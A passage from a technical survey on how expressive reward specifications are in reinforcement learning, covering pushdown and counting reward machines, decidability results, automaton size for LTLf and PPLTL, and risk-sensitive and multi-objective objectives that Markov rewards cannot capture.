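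A stack with several kinds of symbol can also store the order of a sequence. In the paper's main example, a robot must find a treasure in a maze and return by exactly the same route. The machine stores each move on the way in. On the way back, each move must be the opposite of the top symbol, which the machine then removes. After up, up, right, the top symbol is "right", so the robot must go left, then down twice. The pigeonhole argument applies to routes as well as numbers, so no finite automaton can check routes of every length.

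These machines can reward exactly the behaviours that form deterministic context-free languages. They can't reward repeating the route from the entrance in its original order, because the first move is at the bottom of the stack.

The agent's policy can depend on the whole stack or only on its top k symbols. For routes of up to 20 moves, there are about 1.5 trillion possible stacks, but the top symbol has only four possible values, or five counting the empty stack. In tests on 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 mazes, agents that saw only the top symbol learned the task in all three, while agents that saw the whole stack learned it only in the smallest.

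Seeing only the top symbol of the stack isn't always enough for the agent. In another experiment, the stack holds one symbol for each of up to five paint stains, and ordering i units of soap costs i/(i + 1). One order for two units costs ⅔, while two orders for one unit each cost 1 in total. The agent therefore has to see how many symbols are on the stack to place the cheapest order.

A stack can also help agents complete longer tasks than they trained on. In tests, agents that learned separate policies for subtasks eventually completed eight deliveries consistently, although they had trained on only four. In another experiment, with continuous movement, the agent had to touch eight numbered balls and then touch two other balls in an order determined by the stack. On the larger map, only the agent with the stack learned the task, while an agent with a recurrent neural network did not. However,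 this task is regular because there are only eight symbols to store, so a reward machine with fewer than 1,000 states could express it.

### Adding counters

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) gives a machine one or more counters that hold non-negative whole numbers. The machine can only test whether a counter is zero. The current state, the label and the results of these tests determine the next state, the reward and a fixed amount to add to or subtract from each counter.

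One counter is enough for the parcels. A stack of identical tokens can do everything one counter can, and a counter can't store a route. Two counters can handle some tasks that a single stack can't. In one example, a robot collects a random amount of mail, makes one coffee for each item and then delivers everything. One way to check this is to add 1 to both counters for each item of mail, subtract 1 from the first for each coffee, and subtract 1 from the second for each delivery. A machine with one stack would use up its tokens checking the coffees and have none left to check the deliveries.

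The counting automaton for this task has three non-terminal states regardless of the amount of mail, while an ordinary reward machine needs a state for every combination of stage and counter values. Bester and colleagues also found that their agents needed fewer samples than agents with reward machines. In their letter task, an agent must see the letter A some number of times, then B and C, and then D as many times as it saw A. One counting automaton covered every number of As, while the comparison used a separate reward machine, with its own policy, for each number. This explains part of the advantage, because a single reward machine with a state for every combination would give the agent the same product of environment and machine states to learn in.

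In another version of the letter task, each visit to A has a ½ probability of turning it into B. Any number of visits is possible, so no finite machine covers every case. But there are more than 20 visits in only about one episode in a million, so a finite machine that counts to 20 would almost always be enough.

Marvin Minsky showed that two counters can simulate any computer program. One counter stores the program's entire memory as a single number, and the other is used to multiply and divide that number. This requires long series of silent moves, which update the counters without reading any input. Without silent moves, two counters that change by at most 1 per step can have only 441 combinations of values after 20 steps, far fewer than the roughly 1.1 trillion possible routes of 20 moves in four directions.

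This problem arose in the maze experiment, where the counting automaton stored the route as a number in base 4 and the number of updates per move grew exponentially. With this automaton, an agent using ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, solved only the smallest maze. An agent that also learned from simulated experiences with other counter values solved none. Episodes had a limit on real time as well as on steps, so the slow updates may explain much of the failure.

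### Numeric reward machines

Calculating the reward from a number such as distance does not give a reward machine more memory. *Numeric Reward Machines* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) uses the distance to a target in the reward, but yes-or-no events such as arrival still determine the machine's state. In one version, the agent's reward at every step is minus the distance. A general reward machine can already express this on a finite grid, because the distance depends only on the position.

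In another version, the agent gets a small reward r whenever it moves closer to a target and a larger reward R on arrival. If two targets are in opposite corners, every move may bring the agent closer to one of them. It could then earn r/(1 − γ) by walking back and forth forever. The agent is sure to prefer a shortest path only if r is below R(1 − γ), which is 0.1 for R = 1 and γ = 0.9. In a grid world where the agent visits objects, it learned faster with either version than with ordinary reward machines.

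*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) uses a numeric reward machine, in which a variable counts the boxes that a robot has yet to collect. The machine reads only whether this number has just fallen, reached its target or stayed the same. Two non-terminal states are enough to describe the task for any number of boxes. However, each variable must have finitely many values, and software expands the machine into an ordinary reward machine before training. Numeric reward machines therefore make tasks easier to write down but can't express any that ordinary reward machines can't. The paper's learning algorithm, which trains a separate policy for each subtask, scaled better than the alternatives in four domains.

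### Events that carry data

The labels so far come from a finite set. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a language whose events can carry values, such as "moved north by 3". A specification is an expression that describes the allowed sequences of events. After each event, a monitor rewrites the expression to describe what may still follow. If a robot must collect some parcels and then deliver the same number, the expression after two collections means "either collect another or deliver exactly two".

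The expression can also store a value from an event. For example, a robot may learn from a single event that there are seven parcels and then have to make seven deliveries. A counting automaton changes its counters by fixed amounts, so it needs a separate transition for each number the event could contain.

The experiments tested this with numbers from 1 to 10. The agent with the monitor learned the task for all of them, while the counting automata could only fail above 3, because Donnelly and colleagues had built them for numbers up to 3. Within that range, the agent with the monitor learned faster than one using ordinary Q-learning with a counting automaton, but slower than one that also used simulated experiences. In another test, agents that couldn't see the monitor's current expression failed to learn reliably, because the rewards were non-Markovian without it.

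Another claimed advantage is in handling conditional tasks. Suppose the agent visits A some number of times, then B, and must then go to C if it visited A fewer than M times and to D otherwise. One counter is enough under Bester and colleagues' definition, although Donnelly and colleagues argue that a counting automaton needs about M branches. The automaton adds M − 1 to the counter on the first visit to A and subtracts 1 on each later visit until the counter is zero. If the counter is zero when the agent reaches B, the agent must go to D.

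### Formulas about data

Temporal logic can handle data if its propositions are replaced with conditions on numbers or other values. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, use such an extension of LTLf. One of their tasks requires a car to reach a checkpoint and later a goal:

F((x + 0.2)² + (y + 0.08)² < 0.03² ∧ X F((x − 0.2)² + (y − 0.08)² < 0.03²)).

The full logic also has a lookahead operator, which refers to a variable's value at the next step. With it, the logic can express "the battery level never falls by more than 5 in one step". Olivieri and colleagues remove this operator for reward specification. They then replace each condition with a proposition, which gives an ordinary LTLf formula and therefore a finite automaton. During training, a program called an SMT solver determines which conditions are true at each step. The designer no longer has to program a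 labelling function, but the automaton has no additional memory. It can check the parcel task only if the environment's state includes the number of parcels. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) similarly changes reward machines so that their transitions test conditions on the environment's state directly.

The experiments compared four learning methods on a simulated car and a robot arm. In the hardest car task, the agent had to pass two checkpoints in either order and then park at the correct angle. Only one method learned to do this. It combined simulated experiences in other automaton states with hindsight experience replay, which treats the place a failed attempt reached as if it had been the goal. All four methods used the same automaton, so the results compare ways of learning rather than what the logic can express.

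First-order LTL goes further, because its quantifiers can range over temporal formulas. It can distinguish individual parcels, as in

∀x G(get(x) → F deliver(x)),

which requires the robot to deliver every parcel it collects.

### What remains decidable

A question is decidable if some algorithm always answers it correctly. Three questions matter for specifications:

- Emptiness, called satisfiability for formulas: does any trace satisfy the specification?
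- Equivalence: do the same traces satisfy two specifications?
- Inclusion: does every trace that satisfies one specification also satisfy another?

Michael Rabin and Dana Scott gave methods in 1959 that settle all three for finite automata. For context-free languages, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, Micha Perles and Eliahu Shamir showed in 1961 that emptiness is decidable. The decidability of equivalence for deterministic pushdown automata was open for about thirty years until Géraud Sénizergues proved it in 1997. Applying his result to each reward value also settles whether two pushdown reward machines always give the same rewards.

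Inclusion, the question of whether one automaton accepts every trace that another accepts, is undecidable even for deterministic automata with a single counter. The proof uses traces that list the instructions a two-counter machine executes and the results of its zero tests. One automaton can check that a trace follows the machine's program and treats the first counter correctly, and another can do the same for the second counter. A trace that both accept is a complete run that halts. If the second automaton's accepting and rejecting states are swapped, it accepts every trace that the first accepts exactly when the program never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every program.

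A machine with two counters can run the program itself and accept only if the program halts, so emptiness is undecidable too. Equivalence is therefore also undecidable, because testing a machine for emptiness is the same as testing whether it is equivalent to a machine that accepts nothing.

The lookahead operator has a similar effect, because a formula can require two numbers in the trace to change at each step as the program's counters would. Without lookahead, a solver only has to determine which conditions can be true together at a single step. For first-order LTL, *A general automata model for first-order temporal logics (extended version)* (Geatti, Gianola and Gigante, 2024) gives a simpler proof, for finite traces, that the monodic case is decidable, which was already known. In a monodic formula, each temporal subformula has at most one free variable. The formula about individual parcels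 is monodic, but a rule about the order of two parcels generally isn't.

| Specification | Emptiness or satisfiability | Equivalence | Inclusion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automata, including expanded numeric reward machines | decidable | decidable | decidable | Rabin and Scott |
| Deterministic pushdown automata | decidable | decidable | undecidable | Bar-Hillel, Perles and Shamir; Sénizergues; the argument above |
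| Machines with two counters | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable | Minsky |
| Runtime Monitoring Language | open | open | open | Donnelly and colleagues |
| LTLf over data, no lookahead | decidable if the theory of the data is | same | same | Olivieri and colleagues |
| LTLf over data, with lookahead | undecidable, but a search finds a satisfying trace if there is one and the theory is decidable | undecidable | undecidable | Olivieri and colleagues |
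| Monodic first-order LTL | decidable under conditions on the theory and without equality | same | same | Geatti and colleagues |
| Full first-order LTL | undecidable, and no search is guaranteed to find every satisfiable formula | undecidable | undecidable | Geatti and colleagues |

The entries for the Runtime Monitoring Language follow Donnelly and colleagues, who leave decidability open. If its expressions can store two numbers, test each for zero and change each by 1, they can simulate a two-counter machine, so all three questions are undecidable.

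### Training on an undecidable language

An agent can still learn from a machine with two counters. A program can compute the next reward in a single update, using only the current state, the counter values and the new label. The undecidable questions are about all possible traces, but training uses only the traces the agent produces.

This requires a limit on silent moves, because otherwise the machine might keep computing between two environment steps and never return a reward. Bester and colleagues avoid this problem in their product, where the machine makes one transition per environment step.

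With two counters, the designer no longer has a general way to check whether any trace satisfies the task. If the agent never gets the reward for success, the task may be impossible or merely too hard to complete by chance. A computer can search through longer and longer traces and will eventually find one that satisfies the task if one exists, but otherwise the search never ends. There is also no general method to check that a simplified specification still describes the same task.

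A time limit makes both questions decidable because it leaves only finitely many traces to test. In the parcel task, each step has three possible labels (collection, delivery or neither), so there are about 3.5 billion traces of 20 steps.

### Optimal policies when the product is infinite

With a stack or counters, the product has to include everything in the machine's memory, so it may have infinitely many states.

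*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* shows that value iteration, a form of dynamic programming, still converges to the optimal values if rewards are discounted. The stack can grow without limit, but the rewards are bounded because they take only finitely many values. Discounting also limits how much symbols deep in the stack affect the optimal values. If there are no silent moves, the machine can remove at most one symbol per step, so two stacks with the same top 66 symbols give the same rewards for 66 steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, their optimal values differ by less than 0.01.

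The paper also gives a condition under which a policy that sees only the top k symbols is as good as one that sees the whole stack. For every state of the environment and the machine, any two stacks with the same top k symbols must have the same optimal value and optimal actions. Nobody can check this for infinitely many stacks, so the paper suggests limiting the stack's height, for example to the length of an episode.

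Bester and colleagues prove that their version of Q-learning converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions. They assume a maximum episode length, which limits the counters and makes the product finite. Their theorem therefore covers only bounded versions of the tasks, which a large enough reward machine could also express.

Levina and colleagues state that their 2025 algorithm still guarantees an optimal policy when the agent stores its values in a table. Donnelly and colleagues give no convergence guarantee for infinitely many monitor states, and their experiments use finitely many. Olivieri and colleagues prove nothing about optimal policies. Their automaton is finite, but the car's position is continuous, and they train neural networks.

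Without discounting, finding the optimal value can be undecidable. *Recursive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies environments made up of MDPs that can call one another, as functions do in a program. These environments can represent any finite environment combined with a context-free task. Questions about whether they terminate are undecidable in general, so the paper proves its learning guarantees for restricted cases.

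## The size of formulas, automata and reward tables

Even when a finite automaton can express a task, the automaton may be too large to use. Suppose a robot must visit n places in any order. If pᵢ means "the robot is at place i", the formula is

F p₁ ∧ F p₂ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ,

and each further place adds one short term. The smallest deterministic automaton has 2ⁿ states, one for each set of places visited so far. That is 1,024 states for 10 places and 1,048,576 for 20.

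An automaton needs a different state for each of these sets. Suppose place i is in set A but not in set B, and the robot then visits every place except i. This completes the task if the robot had already visited the places in A, but not if it had visited only those in B. An automaton in the same state for both sets would accept both traces or reject both.

A longer formula can have a smaller automaton. If the robot must visit the n places in a fixed order, the formula F(p₁ ∧ X F(p₂ ∧ X F(p₃ ∧ …))) has more operators, but n + 1 states are enough, because the automaton only stores how many places the robot has visited in order.

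### The reward table

A Markov reward for the n places needs the set of visited places in its state. In a hall with ten doors, each leading to one room, the robot has 20 possible moves (into and out of each room), so a reward table for positions alone has 20 entries. Adding the visited set increases this to 20 × 1,024 = 20,480 entries, and with 20 rooms the table has about 42 million. A quarter of these entries are never used, because they are for leaving a room the robot has not yet visited.

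The designer does not have to write this table out. A two-state automaton for each place can record whether the robot has been there, and a short program can give the reward once all of them are in the state "visited". *The Σ-Chain Product* (Borelli, Bresolin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two representations in general. A list of n small automata takes space proportional to n, while their product has at least 2ⁿ states. The list makes the reward shorter to write, but an agent that learns with a table of values must still estimate one for every pair of position and visited set.

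The number of possible labels also grows exponentially with the number of propositions. Hausmann, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* that 20 propositions already give about a million. If all combinations can occur, a full transition table for 20 places has about a trillion entries. Tools therefore store transitions symbolically, using conditions such as "p₃ is true".

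### Listing policies, runs or examples

Alice, the designer in Abel and colleagues' paper, states a task by listing acceptable policies or ranking runs. In the hall with ten rooms, the shortest successful runs take 19 moves, and there are 10! = 3,628,800 of them, one for each order of visiting the rooms. With 20 rooms there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Each order requires a different deterministic policy, so a list of all acceptable policies is at least as long. A ranking that puts every successful run of 19 moves above every failed one must cover 10 billion runs. Abel and colleagues' linear program runs in time polynomial in the length of Alice's list of policies.

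A designer could give a few labelled examples and let software infer the formula. But if the longest example has N steps, "p occurs within the first N steps" fits the examples as well as F p does. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues, 2026) proves that, on finite traces, most fragments of LTL contain formulas that no finite set of examples can uniquely identify. A pattern like "any number of empty labels, then p" does rule out every version with a deadline, because it stands for infinitely many traces.

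### Past and future formulas

Pure-past LTL (PPLTL), whose operators include Y ("yesterday"), S ("since") and O ("once"), is as expressive as LTLf on finite traces, but its automata are smaller in the worst case. For a formula of length m, the bounds are

- 2^O(m) states for a deterministic automaton from PPLTL
- 2^O(m) states for a nondeterministic automaton from LTLf
- 2^(2^O(m)) states for a deterministic automaton from LTLf.

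Aminof and colleagues trace the LTLf bounds to 2015 work by De Giacomo and Vardi, and the PPLTL bound to a 2020 paper by De Giacomo, Di Stasio, Fuggitti and Rubin.

An automaton reads a trace from the beginning, which suits past formulas. The formula Y φ is true now if φ was true one step ago. The formula φ S ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true one step ago. The automaton can therefore update all the truth values by storing one bit per subformula, and m subformulas give 2ᵐ combinations of bits.

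For a future formula, the automaton has to store the conditions that the rest of the trace must satisfy. There may be several ways to satisfy the formula, each with its own set of conditions. A nondeterministic automaton picks one of these sets. A deterministic automaton tracks all the sets that are still possible, so its states are sets of sets, which accounts for the second exponential.

### A task that forces 2^(2ⁿ) states

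Suppose a robot scans parcel codes of n bits each and then receives one query code. It succeeds if the query matches a code it has scanned. Let s mark the step before each parcel code and q the step before the query, and let b mean that the current bit is 1. Writing Xⁱ for i "next" operators in a row, the formula is

F(s ∧ M₁ ∧ … ∧ Mₙ), where Mᵢ = (Xⁱ b ∧ F(q ∧ Xⁱ b)) ∨ (Xⁱ ¬b ∧ F(q ∧ Xⁱ ¬b)).

Mᵢ means that bit i of this parcel code equals bit i of the query. The formula's length grows with n².

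Because the query comes last, a deterministic automaton must store the set of codes scanned so far. If two sets differ, some code is in only one of them, and when that code is the query, the robot succeeds with one set and fails with the other. Each set therefore needs its own state, and since there are 2ⁿ codes, the automaton needs at least 2^(2ⁿ) states. With 5-bit codes, the formula has 142 symbols and the automaton has at least 2³² (about 4.3 billion) states. A nondeterministic automaton can guess which parcel will match and store only that code, so it needs at most about 130 states on traces of this form.

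### Neither logic is always shorter

The same task shows that LTLf can be exponentially shorter than PPLTL. A PPLTL formula with m subformulas has an automaton with at most about 2ᵐ states. The task needs 2^(2ⁿ) states, so m must be at least about 2ⁿ. For 20-bit codes, the LTLf formula has 1,162 symbols, while every equivalent PPLTL formula has at least about a million.

Reversing every trace, so that the query comes first and the parcels follow, gives an example for the opposite direction. Replacing X with Y and U with S turns the LTLf formula into a PPLTL formula of the same length for the reversed task. The reversed task has no short LTLf formula, because the same replacement would turn it into a short PPLTL formula for the original task, which has none. Aminof and colleagues cite Artale and coauthors for the general result that translation in either direction is at least exponential in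 the worst case.

On infinite traces, one can also add past operators to LTL instead of replacing the future ones. Azzopardi, Lidell and Piterman (2024), in *A Direct Translation from LTL with Past to Deterministic Rabin Automata*, report that some of the resulting formulas are exponentially shorter than any LTL equivalent. They illustrate the advantage with the rule that p is true exactly when q and r have both occurred:

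G(p ↔ (O q ∧ O r)).

Their LTL version spells out the two possible orders of q and r. With n conditions, such a list would have n! orders, but LTL doesn't need the list. If φ W ψ means "φ holds unless ψ", the rule is equivalent to

(¬p W q) ∧ (¬p W r) ∧ (((¬p ∧ ¬q) W (p ∧ q)) ∨ ((¬p ∧ ¬r) W (p ∧ r))) ∧ G(p → X G p).

In words, p doesn't occur before q or before r, starts at the same step as one of them, and then stays true. This version grows only linearly with the number of conditions, so although the example shows that past operators are convenient, the exponential gap has to come from other formulas.

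### From automata back to formulas

The known methods for turning a counter-free automaton into a formula are even more expensive. For finite traces, Thomas Wilke published a translation in 1999. According to *Specifying Robustness* (2013), an automaton with n states and m labels gives an LTL formula of length at most

m × 2^(2^O(n ln n)).

*On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (Boker, Lehtinen and Sickert, 2022) gives the first translation from deterministic automata on infinite traces to LTL formulas whose length is bounded by a fixed number of stacked exponentials. The formula's length is at most triply exponential in the automaton's size, and its operators are nested to at most doubly exponential depth, but much shorter formulas may be enough.

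Boker and colleagues do settle the case where every step has the same label and only the length of the trace matters. An equivalent formula then grows linearly with the size of a deterministic automaton and quadratically with the size of a nondeterministic one. Suppose a robot runs laps of 10 or 11 steps and must stop at the end of a lap. A nondeterministic automaton with 11 states accepts exactly the possible lengths. The largest length that no combination of laps adds up to is 89. A formula with operators nested d deep has the same truth value for all lengths above d, so a formula for this task must nest operators at least 89 deep. A deterministic automaton needs 91 states.

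How the designer stores the automaton also affects how easy it is to find a short formula. The two-state automaton for a single place is a reset automaton, meaning that each label either leaves every state unchanged or sends all states to the same one. Borelli and colleagues translate chains of reset automata, in which each automaton reads the label and the state of the one before it, into PPLTL formulas of quadratic size. A designer who keeps the n automata separate can use this translation to recover a short formula. This is harder after multiplying them into one automaton, because the product hides the separate parts.

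### What size costs in computation

Reactive synthesis is the problem of finding a strategy that satisfies a formula whatever the environment does. The usual method turns the formula into a deterministic automaton and then solves a game between the agent and the environment on that automaton. Aminof and colleagues give the complexity of synthesis for LTLf+ and PPLTL+, which define the same infinite-trace properties as LTL.

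| Logic | Synthesis | Satisfiability and model checking |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | doubly exponential time | polynomial space |
| LTLf+ | doubly exponential time | exponential space |
| PPLTL+ | singly exponential time | polynomial space |

Every problem in the table is complete for its class, so it is as hard as any problem in that class. Synthesis is complete for doubly exponential time, which is provably more powerful than singly exponential time, so no singly exponential algorithm can solve it.

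PPLTL+ therefore looks like the best choice, but only if the designer can write the task briefly in it. No polynomial-time translation from LTL to PPLTL+ exists, because such a translation would make LTL synthesis solvable in singly exponential time.

For random environments, De Giacomo and colleagues construct Büchi automata with up to 2^(2^O(m)) states for LTLf+ and 2^O(m) for PPLTL+. They note that no construction can improve on these worst cases. Finding an optimal policy then takes polynomial time in the size of the product of the environment and the automaton. The automaton multiplies the number of states here, as it does for a learning agent.

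Even so, an automaton built part by part may be much larger than necessary. Suppose the robot must visit each of ten places infinitely often. A Büchi automaton needs only 11 states to check this, because it can wait for place 1, then place 2 and so on, and start again after place 10. Checking that the robot visits every place infinitely often therefore takes far less memory than checking that it visits every place once. In De Giacomo and colleagues' construction, joining two automata with "and" multiplies their sizes and doubles the result, so ten two-state automata give 524,288 states before any simplification. They recommend minimising the automata at every step, although finding the smallest one can be NP-complete for "infinitely often" tasks.

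### Do the worst cases occur in practice?

De Giacomo and colleagues leave the implementation for MDPs to future work, so there are no measured sizes or times for MDPs yet. For synthesis, Hausmann and colleagues built the first solvers for LTLf+ and PPLTL+. Their first solver converts every part of the formula into an "infinitely often" or "eventually always" condition. Solving a game with n positions and k of these conditions takes time on the order of k! × nᵏ⁺². Their second solver handles safety and guarantee parts directly, which avoids some of the nested computation, and it was often but not always much faster in their tests.

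They also report that the worst-case growth for LTLf rarely appears in practice, and that the deterministic automaton is often smaller than the nondeterministic one it comes from. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) likewise say in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* that task formulas in reinforcement learning are often simple and not deeply nested, so existing tools compile them in milliseconds. One of their objectives, that an intruder eventually gets in and never collides with anyone, needs only three automaton states.

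This is a good reply to the example with parcel codes, since few designers would write such a formula. It is a weaker reply to the example with n places, where the formula has no nested temporal operators but still requires about a million states for 20 places. The number of states there depends on how many subtasks the agent can complete independently of one another. The standard benchmarks have few such subtasks, so fast compilation on them is weak evidence that a task with 20 errands would also compile quickly.

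The learning problem can still be large even when compilation is fast. Adalat and colleagues train several agents at once, and their product combines the environment's state with one automaton state per agent and the time elapsed. Three agents with four-state automata and episodes of up to 100 steps would multiply the number of environment states by 4³ × 101 = 6,464. Nash-Q, one of the learning methods they tested, computes an equilibrium between the agents at each state. It finished on a small repeated matrix game but timed out after 96 hours in all the other environments. Those environments are also much larger, so the automata alone don't explain the timeouts.

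The environment can also shrink the product. If the 20 rooms lie in a row and the robot can enter each one only from the room before it, only 21 of the 1,048,576 visited sets can occur. An algorithm that builds the product step by step from the starting state never creates states for the others.

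## Objectives that depend on the distribution of outcomes

Truth values, discounted returns and limit averages all rank policies by an average over runs. Some requirements depend on more than an average. An investor may care how widely results vary, and a regulator may demand success in at least half of all runs.

### Aversion to spread

Suppose a robot does two jobs in a row. Each time it chooses between a job that pays 1 coin and a job that pays nothing. Compare two lotteries:

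- Steady: the robot does one paid job and one unpaid job, and a fair coin decides the order.
- Uneven: the robot tosses a fair coin once, then does two paid jobs on heads and two unpaid jobs on tails.

Both earn 1 coin on average. The steady lottery earns exactly 1 in every run, while the uneven one earns 2 or 0, so a designer who dislikes spread prefers the steady one. But let x₁ and y₁ be the discounted rewards for a paid and an unpaid first job, and x₂ and y₂ those for the second. Both lotteries then have the value

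½ (x₁ + y₁ + x₂ + y₂),

so every Markov reward ranks them equally.

The problem arises because gains add up over several steps. If the whole gain comes in one transition, the designer can change the reward assigned to it. Skalse and Abate mention a choice between 5 for certain and an even chance of 11 or 0. The gamble has the higher mean, 5.5, but a designer who wants the robot to avoid it can assign the 11 a reward of 9, which lowers the gamble's mean reward to 4.5.

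### Which transformations of the return are possible

Economists usually model risk aversion by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to the total, so that a second coin adds less than the first. Skalse and Abate prove that no second Markov reward can have a return equal to the first reward's return transformed in this way. If two Markov rewards share a discount factor of at least 0.5 and rank all conceivable runs in the same order, one return is an affine function of the other, meaning a positive multiple plus a constant. This rules out the standard exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utilities.

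For strictly concave functions, the two-job example gives a short proof that holds for every discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the return is 1.9 if both jobs are paid, 1 if only the first is, 0.9 if only the second is, and 0 if neither is. Under any Markov reward, the returns for "both" and "neither" must have the same sum as those for "only the first" and "only the second". The square roots of the original returns add up to 1.38 for the first pair and 1.95 for the second, so no Markov reward can have these square roots as its returns.

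Skalse and Abate leave open whether their theorem needs the condition on the discount factor. An example with one state, three actions and γ = 0.1 shows that it needs some such condition. Suppose one reward table gives the actions rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and a second gives them 0, 1 and 1.5. In both tables, the discounted later rewards add up to too little to make up for a worse action now. Both returns therefore rank runs by the first action, then by the second, and so on, but neither return is an affine function of the other.

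The theorem also depends on including runs that a particular environment can't produce. In a tree-shaped environment, where each run ends in its own final state, a Markov reward can reproduce any transformation of the return. Skalse and Abate object that the designer must then know the environment in detail, and that the reward would not work in a different one.

### Functions of a run and functions of the whole distribution

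A history-dependent reward can express a concave utility f if the reward at each step is the increase in f(total). If f is the square root, the first coin gives a reward of 1 and the second 0.41, so the steady lottery is worth 1 and the uneven one 0.71. These preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

Variance is different because it depends on the distribution of outcomes across runs, not on any single run. A robot that always does two paid jobs has a variance of 0, and so does one that never does a paid job. The uneven lottery, which follows one or the other at random, has a variance of 1. A designer who minimises variance would rank the lottery below both robots, but no history-dependent reward can do this, because it always gives the lottery a value halfway between theirs.

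Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean return over the worst fraction α of runs. It fails in the same way. In this example α is ½:

| Policy | Returns 0 | Returns 1 | Returns 2 | Mean of worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | never | always | never | 1 |
| Y | ¼ | never | ¾ | 1 |
| Fair coin decides between X and Y | ⅛ | ½ | ⅜ | 0.75 |

Although no history-dependent reward reproduces the CVaR ranking, one can still lead to the best policy. The CVaR of a return G is the highest value, over all numbers c, of

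c − E[max(c − G, 0)] / α.

For a fixed c, this is the expectation of a function of the run. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott used this fact in 2011 to optimise CVaR. If the designer knows the value of c for the best policy, every policy that maximises the expectation at that value also maximises CVaR. Finding that value requires knowledge of the environment.

### A minimum probability of success

*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan et al., 2025) describes a farmer who fears a poor harvest. The farmer may ask how likely the yield is to fall below 2 tons. This probability is the expectation of a function that is 1 for runs below 2 tons and 0 for the rest, so a history-dependent reward can express it. The farmer may instead ask what yield they can be 90% certain of reaching. That yield, the value at risk, is a quantile of the distribution, not an average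 over runs.

The requirement "succeed with probability at least 0.5, and beyond that be indifferent" also cannot be expressed as an average over runs of some function of trajectories.

1. Let one policy always succeed, with value V₁, and another never succeed, with value V₀.
2. A policy that follows the first with probability p and otherwise the second has the value pV₁ + (1 − p)V₀.
3. The policies with p = 0.5 and p = 1 both meet the requirement, so their values must be equal. This is possible only if V₁ = V₀.
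4. The policy with p = 0.4 then has the same value too, although it does not meet the requirement.

The proof covers Markov rewards, reward machines and temporal formulas. To express the requirement, the designer has to average first and then apply the cut-off to the resulting probability.

### Several objectives

Suppose that at every step a robot delivers coffee with probability p and mail otherwise. Its expected rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, are p for coffee and 1 − p for mail. A designer who wants the worse-served recipient to do as well as possible ranks policies by the smaller of the two numbers, so p = ½ is best. The value under a Markov reward is linear in p, so any Markov reward that makes p = ½ optimal gives every p the same value.

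Skalse and Abate prove that if a Markov reward ranks policies the same way as a rule for combining k rewards, then a weighted sum of those k rewards also gives that ranking. A policy's value under each reward is linear in its occupancy measure, and its value under the Markov reward can't change while its values under the k rewards stay fixed, so its value under the Markov reward must be a weighted sum of the other k values. Apart from degenerate cases, no Markov reward can therefore express maximising the smallest value, counting how many values reach their targets, or maximising one value once another has reached a threshold.

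They compare this theorem with one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi showed that if a group and all its members maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Here the separate rewards correspond to the members and the single reward to the group. Harsanyi's theorem considers all lotteries over finitely many outcomes, whereas a policy can produce only some lotteries over infinitely many runs, so the new theorem needed its own proof.

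The coffee and mail example also shows that fairness on average differs from fairness within a run. If a robot tosses a coin once and then delivers only coffee or only mail, both recipients have the same expected reward, but in every run one of them gets nothing. To avoid this, a designer can maximise the expected value of the smaller of the two recipients' total rewards in each run. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) study such nonlinear functions of accumulated rewards. Their method finds an approximately optimal policy whose decisions depend on the time and the rewards collected so far.

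Another option is to use several rewards and set a lower bound for each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that such bounds can separate a finite list of acceptable policies from a finite list of unacceptable ones if and only if no unacceptable policy's occupancy measure is a weighted average of the acceptable policies' measures. A single reward with one bound is enough if and only if no weighted average of the acceptable policies' measures equals a weighted average of the unacceptable policies' measures.

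XOR, the task of pressing different buttons in two rooms, fails the second condition because the halfway point between AB and BA is also the halfway point between AA and BB, but two rewards are enough to express it. The first pays 1 for each press of B and the second pays −1. Miura sets a lower bound of 2 on the first reward's return and −8 on the second's, so the discounted number of B presses must lie between 2 and 8. That number is 5 for AB and BA, 0 for AA and 10 for BB. For deterministic policies, some set of bounds always works unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy have the same occupancy measure. However, the bounds also admit policies that were never listed as acceptable, such as one that chooses at random between A and B in both rooms.

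### Objectives with different discount factors

A weighted sum may not be enough if the objectives discount at different rates. Suppose an agent chooses each day between play, which is worth 1 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work, which is worth 0.9 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding up the two objectives gives these values:

- Always play: 2
- Always work: 9
- Play on the first day, then always work: 9.1

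The third plan is best, but there is only one state, so every day looks the same to the agent. A Markov reward that makes this plan optimal must make both actions optimal in that state, so playing forever is optimal too. An agent that compares 1 with 0.9 again each morning will play every day while planning to work the next.

Pitis, Bailey and Ba (2022), in *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations*, connect their impossibility result to this kind of procrastination in humans. They add two conditions to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, Pareto indifference (the agent is indifferent between options that are equally good on every objective) and dynamic consistency (the agent doesn't abandon a plan merely because time has passed). Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, attributes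 the conflict to discount factors that may differ between objectives. In the example, a reward that depends on the date solves the problem, but it has to multiply the weight of work relative to play by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 every day.

### Required randomness and coverage

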